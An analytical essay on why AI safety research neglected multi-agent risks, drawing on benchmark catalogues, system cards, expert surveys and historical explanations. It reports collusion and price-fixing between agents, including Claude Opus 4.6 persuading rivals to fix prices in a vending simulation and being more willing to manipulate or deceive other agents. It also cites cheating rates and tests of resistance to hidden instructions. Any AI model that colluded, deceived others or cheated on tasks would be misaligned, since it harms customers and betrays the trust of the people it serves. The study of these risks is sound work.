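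One of the nine, ColludeBench, includes a market with two sellers. Collusion there cut the customers' total gain from 79.3 to zero, and a statistical test identified the colluding runs without a false alarm. This is useful evidence about whether an auditor can detect collusion, but weaker evidence about how often agents would start colluding by themselves.

Li and colleagues found no benchmark that tests whether one agent's error spreads through a system in real use. Such a test would be hard to run responsibly because, if the error did spread, the test would have caused a real failure. A sandbox avoids this, but its designers must choose in advance which agents to connect and how, and those choices may determine whether an error spreads.

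Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings agree and 0 when there is no agreement. It was 0.10, no better than chance. Grok 4.20 ranked last at refusing harmful requests but first at resisting hidden instructions in one of the other tests. Hardt's defence of benchmarks, that rankings hold even when scores don't, fails here.

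The tests may still be sound, because refusing a criminal's request and ignoring a malicious email are different abilities, and a model could easily have one without the other. One of the four tests also hardly ranked the models, because 10 of the 12 scored zero. None of the four was a multi-agent benchmark, so this check can't show whether a model that does well alone also does well with other agents.

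### What developers and outside testers report

A count of benchmarks doesn't show which ones influence decisions about releasing a model. Developers describe the tests behind those decisions in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It did rule out the need for the next, stricter level. Both judgements concern how much one model adds to the abilities of a person who wants a weapon, and no other agent needs to be present.

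Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception, since it mentions a test with several agents. When instructed to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly in that test, Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive the other participants. Andon Labs, a company that has models run competing vending machines in a simulation, reported that Opus 4.6 also persuaded its rivals to fix prices. The model did this in messages that a reader of the transcript could see, whereas the Q-learning programs left no messages.

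Outside testers also mostly score one model at a time. Suppose a tester finds that model A cheats on 4% of tasks and model B on 50%. That difference matters to anyone choosing between them. But each rate measures one model's conduct, so we can't use it to predict how A would behave when it has to deal with B.

Even a team of identical agents is hard to predict from such a rate. If ten copies of model A each cheat 4% of the time, independently of each other, at least one will cheat in 34% of jobs. If they all cheat on the same jobs, the figure stays at 4%, but no copy is honest on those jobs. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn about this second case, in which agents built on similar models fail together, in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They also warn that agents may adopt each other's errors instead of correcting them.

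A company that owns every agent in a team can at least test the team as a whole. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, also covers agents from several organisations that share a marketplace or meet on the open internet. Some failures in these settings are beyond any one organisation's control, and the framework lists multi-agent evaluation among the gaps that researchers still need to fill.

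Hammond and colleagues suggest that rival developers may have to coordinate such tests, and that commercial secrecy could get in the way. Secrecy is a serious obstacle for models still in development, but less so for released models, which anyone can pay to use and which already play poker against each other in Google's Game Arena.

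## Why safety research studied the problems it did

Safety researchers could have studied interacting agents years before the tests of 2025 and 2026. Axelrod ran his tournaments around 1980, and anyone could download Melting Pot from 2021 on. But safety researchers at the leading companies mostly worked on other things.

### What the counts show

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for every paper relevant to safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and sorted them into nine approaches. None was specifically about multi-agent safety, which they defined as understanding and reducing risks from interactions between AI systems.

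The count of zero depends partly on how the researchers defined safety research. They knew that these companies, particularly DeepMind, had published papers on multi-agent interaction in general, and cited the expanded version of Melting Pot as an example. Someone else might have counted a test of whether agents clean a shared river as safety research. The count also covers only published work and ends before companies had sold many agents.

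In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) made a larger comparison that included universities. They compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination. With the help of a language model, they found only 163 papers that seriously engaged with the other field or combined the concerns of both. Another model then sorted those papers into 15 themes. The most common theme, that safety claims need better evidence, appeared in about three quarters of the 163 papers. The rarest, that making each system safe does not make many systems safe together, appeared in six.

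Those six papers are about 4% of the 163 that were searched for this theme. Nobody searched the rest of the 3,555, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list collusion between agents among the concerns they found mostly in safety papers. They also did not check the model's themes against independent human judgments. The figure is reasonable evidence that safety and ethics researchers rarely talk to each other about interacting systems, but it is little evidence of how often safety researchers study them.

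### What experts fear and what they would fund

Researchers might have neglected these risks because they thought them minor. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in a Delphi study, where people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years.

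The experts rated dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information as the five most severe risks. Multi-agent risk missed this top five, and it missed the top five again when each expert chose three main concerns from the whole list. The five most severe risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so tiny differences decided their order. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even if companies and governments took practical precautions.

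The study's categories may have hidden some of the experts' concern about multi-agent systems. One expert called these systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". If several companies' agents together caused a cyberattack, an expert could reasonably have counted it under cyberattacks. The subject was fairly familiar by then, since 109 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in it, more than for 15 of the other risks. But some of the experts had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may worry about those risks more than their colleagues do.

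An earlier survey gave multi-agent research a much higher place. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 took part. They rated each area from 1 to 5 for importance, meaning that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. They also rated its tractability, meaning that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise":

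| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 2 |
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 8 |
| Safety and new behaviour in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 | 11 |

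The exact ranks mean little, because only six or seven people rated each multi-agent area, and three or four rated the top two areas. If one person had scored multi-agent evaluations one point lower for importance, the area would have fallen from seventh to tenth. The raters chose subjects they knew, so many were probably judging their own field. But that bias would affect every area, so it doesn't easily explain why all the multi-agent areas finished in the top 30.

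The two surveys don't necessarily conflict. Saeri and colleagues asked how much harm a risk might do, while O'Brien and colleagues asked where a modest sum would help. An area that few people have worked on can rank low for potential harm and still rank high as a place where a modest sum would help.

O'Brien and colleagues recommended that funders pay for multi-agent testbeds within two years. The money available then was modest. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems and between AI systems and people, started in 2021 with a $15 million endowment. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety research, had given $25 million in grants for benchmarks of language model agents on real-world tasks. These figures don't cover all funding in the field, and grants for testing agents could also pay for tests with several agents at once.

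### Two warnings in 2020

Two papers had pointed out the gap before any of these counts. Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), usually called ARCHES, classified the ways people hand over tasks to AI by the number of people and systems involved. The examples here are simplified:

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person or organisation** | A person uses an assistant | A company runs a fleet of robots |
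| **Several people or organisations** | A committee shares one adviser | Rival companies' agents trade |

Critch and Krueger thought that safety research concentrated on one person with one system and neglected cases with several people and several systems. They also saw a danger in solving only the simplest case. Once companies can get a single system to do what its owner wants, they have good reason to deploy many of them quickly, perhaps before anyone knows how to keep them safe as a group.

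In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Allan Dafoe, Edward Hughes and colleagues approached the gap through research on games. They observed that the field's famous successes with several players had come mostly in games of pure conflict, while in ordinary life people's interests usually overlap in part. They proposed research on four things that help agents cooperate: understanding each other, communicating, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as rules and markets.

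Ignorance of the problem can't explain why none of the 80 papers in the count was about it. The count began more than a year after both papers came out, and several of Dafoe's co-authors worked at DeepMind, one of the three companies it covered.

### The case against benchmarks

One possible reason is that researchers had learned to prefer problems where they could score progress. Benjamin Recht, who had led the retest of ImageNet, wrote in 2024 that machine learning "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible" and ignores the others. Hill climbing means making a small change, keeping it if the score goes up, and repeating. Recht was responding to David Donoho, who had praised shared data, shared code and competition for making fast progress possible.

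Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues quote the remark in *Position* (ICML 2026) and extend it to safety. They separate whether machines can behave intelligently from whether they can do so while being safe, aligned with human values and understandable. The task often supplies the right answer for the first question. A photograph contains a bird or it doesn't, and the rules of Go are fixed before play begins. The second question requires people to agree on a standard, and they often disagree.

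Fairness, one of their examples, shows how this can happen even when everybody accepts the data. Suppose a bank has two groups of 100 loan applicants. In group A, 50 would repay, and in group B, 20 would. A model treats the groups alike in two ways. It approves 80% of those who would repay, and 80% of the people it approves do repay:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay and get a loan | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
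| Would default and get a loan | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

A person who would default is four times as likely to get a loan if they are in group A. Unless its model predicted perfectly, the bank could remove that difference only by making the groups unequal on one of the other two measures. The bank could not learn from more data which kind of equality to give up.

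Lotfi and colleagues worry that safety researchers are raising scores, such as the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests, before anyone has established that higher scores mean safer models. For ordinary abilities, decades of use have given people some confidence that better scores mean better systems. Lotfi and colleagues also warn that regulators are starting to write benchmarks into rules, which are much harder to change than a research community's habits.

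Lotfi and colleagues use historical examples to argue that benchmarks hold back ideas. Neural networks for translation existed by 1997, but an older statistical method led the benchmarks until about 2014. A newcomer had to compete with a method that already had years of tuning and software behind it. They acknowledge that the better method did eventually lead the benchmarks, and that slow computers and a lack of data had also held it back. They also cite the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to spot the fakes. The paper did not claim better images than rival methods, and a reviewer doubted that it was strong enough. The conference accepted it anyway, so this example is weak evidence that benchmarks do harm.

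Nobody can observe the ideas that were abandoned because of benchmarks, as Lotfi and colleagues concede. They compare the case to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will matter. That is a fair argument for funding varied research, but it doesn't show that the lost ideas were about interacting agents.

The lack of an agreed standard also affects safety research on a single system, and some multi-agent problems are easier to score. Calvano and colleagues could measure how far two pricing programs had raised profits above the competitive level, but there is no similar measure of whether one chatbot has good values. The lack of a standard therefore explains why safety is hard to benchmark better than it explains why researchers studied one system rather than several. The problem is greater when agents have different owners, because someone must then decide whose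 gains and losses count.

### Other reasons to start with one system

The oldest rival explanation comes from the scenarios that made people worry about advanced AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines, which could in turn design even better ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a research institute on the subject in 2000, argued that such a system might improve very quickly. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considered whether the leading project could gain enough of an advantage to control the future. If it could, the goals of that project's system would matter far more than how weaker systems treated each other.

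Whether other systems still matter depends on how fast the leader improves compared with the size of its lead. Suppose two systems double in ability at the same fixed interval, and one started six months earlier. If doubling takes a month, the leader is 2⁶ = 64 times as capable. If doubling takes a year, it is only about 1.4 times as capable, and the other system still matters. Bostrom took the second possibility seriously and gave a chapter to worlds with several powerful systems.

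Researchers can also have reason to study single systems first even if they don't expect one to take over. A developer who can't get an agent to follow instructions can't get it to keep a bargain or obey a rule against price-fixing either. Making an agent honest should make its dealings with others safer, and very capable systems that serve their owners well might work out for themselves how to avoid conflict. But each of the pricing programs did what its owner had asked and customers still paid more, which shows the limit of this argument.

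Companies have a more practical reason to study one model at a time. People will blame a developer whose model helps somebody make a weapon, but blame is harder to assign when two companies' agents drive up a price together. The experts in the Delphi study held developers of general-purpose AI highly responsible for nearly every risk. But Saeri and colleagues point out that how responsible suppliers of computing power are for multi-agent risks depends on how one weighs direct and remote causes. A company that studies how its model behaves with a rival's also pays for knowledge that helps the rival.

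Interaction is also hard to measure, as Leike and colleagues found when they left multi-agent problems out of their gridworlds. It would be hard to measure in any science, even one whose researchers didn't care about leaderboards. Few AI agents interacted with each other until recently, so a safety researcher who wanted to study bargaining between assistants in 2016 would have had to work with hypothetical ones.

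These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead us to expect different things:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Benchmark culture | Researchers adopt the one-system view after shared tests spread, and safety topics with leaderboards grow fastest |
| One dominant system | The view is older than the tests, and people who doubt the scenario turn to several agents first |
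| One system must come first | Multi-agent work waits until researchers can reliably align a single system |
| Companies answer for their own models | Companies publish little on interaction, and charities and universities publish more |
| Interaction is hard to measure | Researchers begin with the interactions that are easiest to score |
| Few agents met | Tests multiply once companies deploy agents |

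### The view is older than Atari

Benchmark culture did not create the picture of one powerful system. Good's essay appeared in 1965, two decades before DARPA's speech tests and 47 years before the Arcade Learning Environment. In 2001, Yudkowsky published a long proposal for making a self-improving AI friendly. Neither work depended on a leaderboard.

The standard tools of Atari research may have helped keep safety research focused on one agent. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set aside superintelligence, which had been a reason to consider only one agent, yet its example was still a cleaning robot working alone. Both that paper and "AI Safety Gridworlds" drew on Atari research, where the standard tools had a single learner, so researchers who used them started with one by default.

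People who doubted that one system would dominate tended to consider several agents. In 2021 Critch published a scenario in which automated companies trade with each other until people lose control of the economy, although no single system takes over. Comments in the Delphi study show both views. One expert expected many narrow agents within five years instead of one superintelligence, and worried about a larger number of smaller harms. Another chose misalignment as a top concern "for classic Bostrom/Yudkowsky reasons", but also feared losing track of millions of interacting agents. Saeri and colleagues did not measure how common each view was.

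### Interpretability grew without a leaderboard

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is a useful test of the benchmark explanation. Lotfi and colleagues note that researchers haven't settled what it requires. Yet leading laboratories set up teams for it and NeurIPS hosted workshops on it. In the Delphi study, 163 experts claimed expertise in AI's lack of transparency or interpretability, more than for any other risk. Interpretability researchers could still improve smaller measures of their own, such as how well a simplified description reproduces a model's output, but the field attracted people without a famous ranking.

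Multi-agent research, by contrast, had SMAC, the Hanabi challenge and Melting Pot by 2021, all with scores and free software. Yet the count of company papers on multi-agent safety in the following years was still zero. A safety topic could therefore grow without a leaderboard, and benchmarks were not enough to make safety researchers study interaction between agents.

Researchers can do interpretability work with one model, as they can most safety tests. This fits the explanations based on one dominant system, on getting one system right first, and on companies' responsibility for their own products. A lack of tools is especially hard to accept as an explanation for DeepMind's record, since the company had built Melting Pot itself.

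Delaney and colleagues considered companies' incentives for each kind of research, and named multi-agent safety as one of three areas that companies might continue to neglect. The best-known catalogue of multi-agent risks, by Hammond and colleagues, indeed came from a project that the Cooperative AI Foundation led and many university researchers joined. But company incentives can't fully explain which problems researchers studied, because the safety papers of 2016 and 2017 concerned imaginary robots and agents on small grids, for which no company was accountable to customers.

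### What changed when agents arrived

Multi-agent safety tests became more common as companies deployed agents based on language models, judging by the nine in Li and colleagues' catalogue. This fits the explanation that researchers were waiting for agents to start interacting. It also suggests they weren't following a strict rule of solving the single-agent problem first, because developers still can't reliably align one system. A weaker version of that rule is still plausible, since most of the benchmarks in the catalogue mainly test something other than multi-agent safety.

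It is hard to tell whether tests of several agents together multiplied because more agents were being deployed or because the tests became easier to run. The language models that made agents common also made test partners easy to get. A researcher can now rent models from several companies and have them talk to each other in English, without first training any of them. Under either explanation, we would therefore expect the tests to multiply at about the same time.

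The new tests also support the explanation based on measurement. Several of them count successful attacks or leaked secrets, which are fairly easy to score because an agent either reveals a piece of information or doesn't. A test of whether two agents struck a fair bargain would need a standard of fairness.

Earlier programs suggest that deployment alone wasn't enough to make safety researchers study how agents interact. Booksellers and petrol stations used pricing programs that reacted to each other years before companies deployed language model agents, and economists studied those programs. Safety researchers could have done the same, but they probably didn't see a petrol station's pricing software as an early form of the AI that worried them. It had one narrow job, and the scenarios familiar to them were about a single machine that could do everything.
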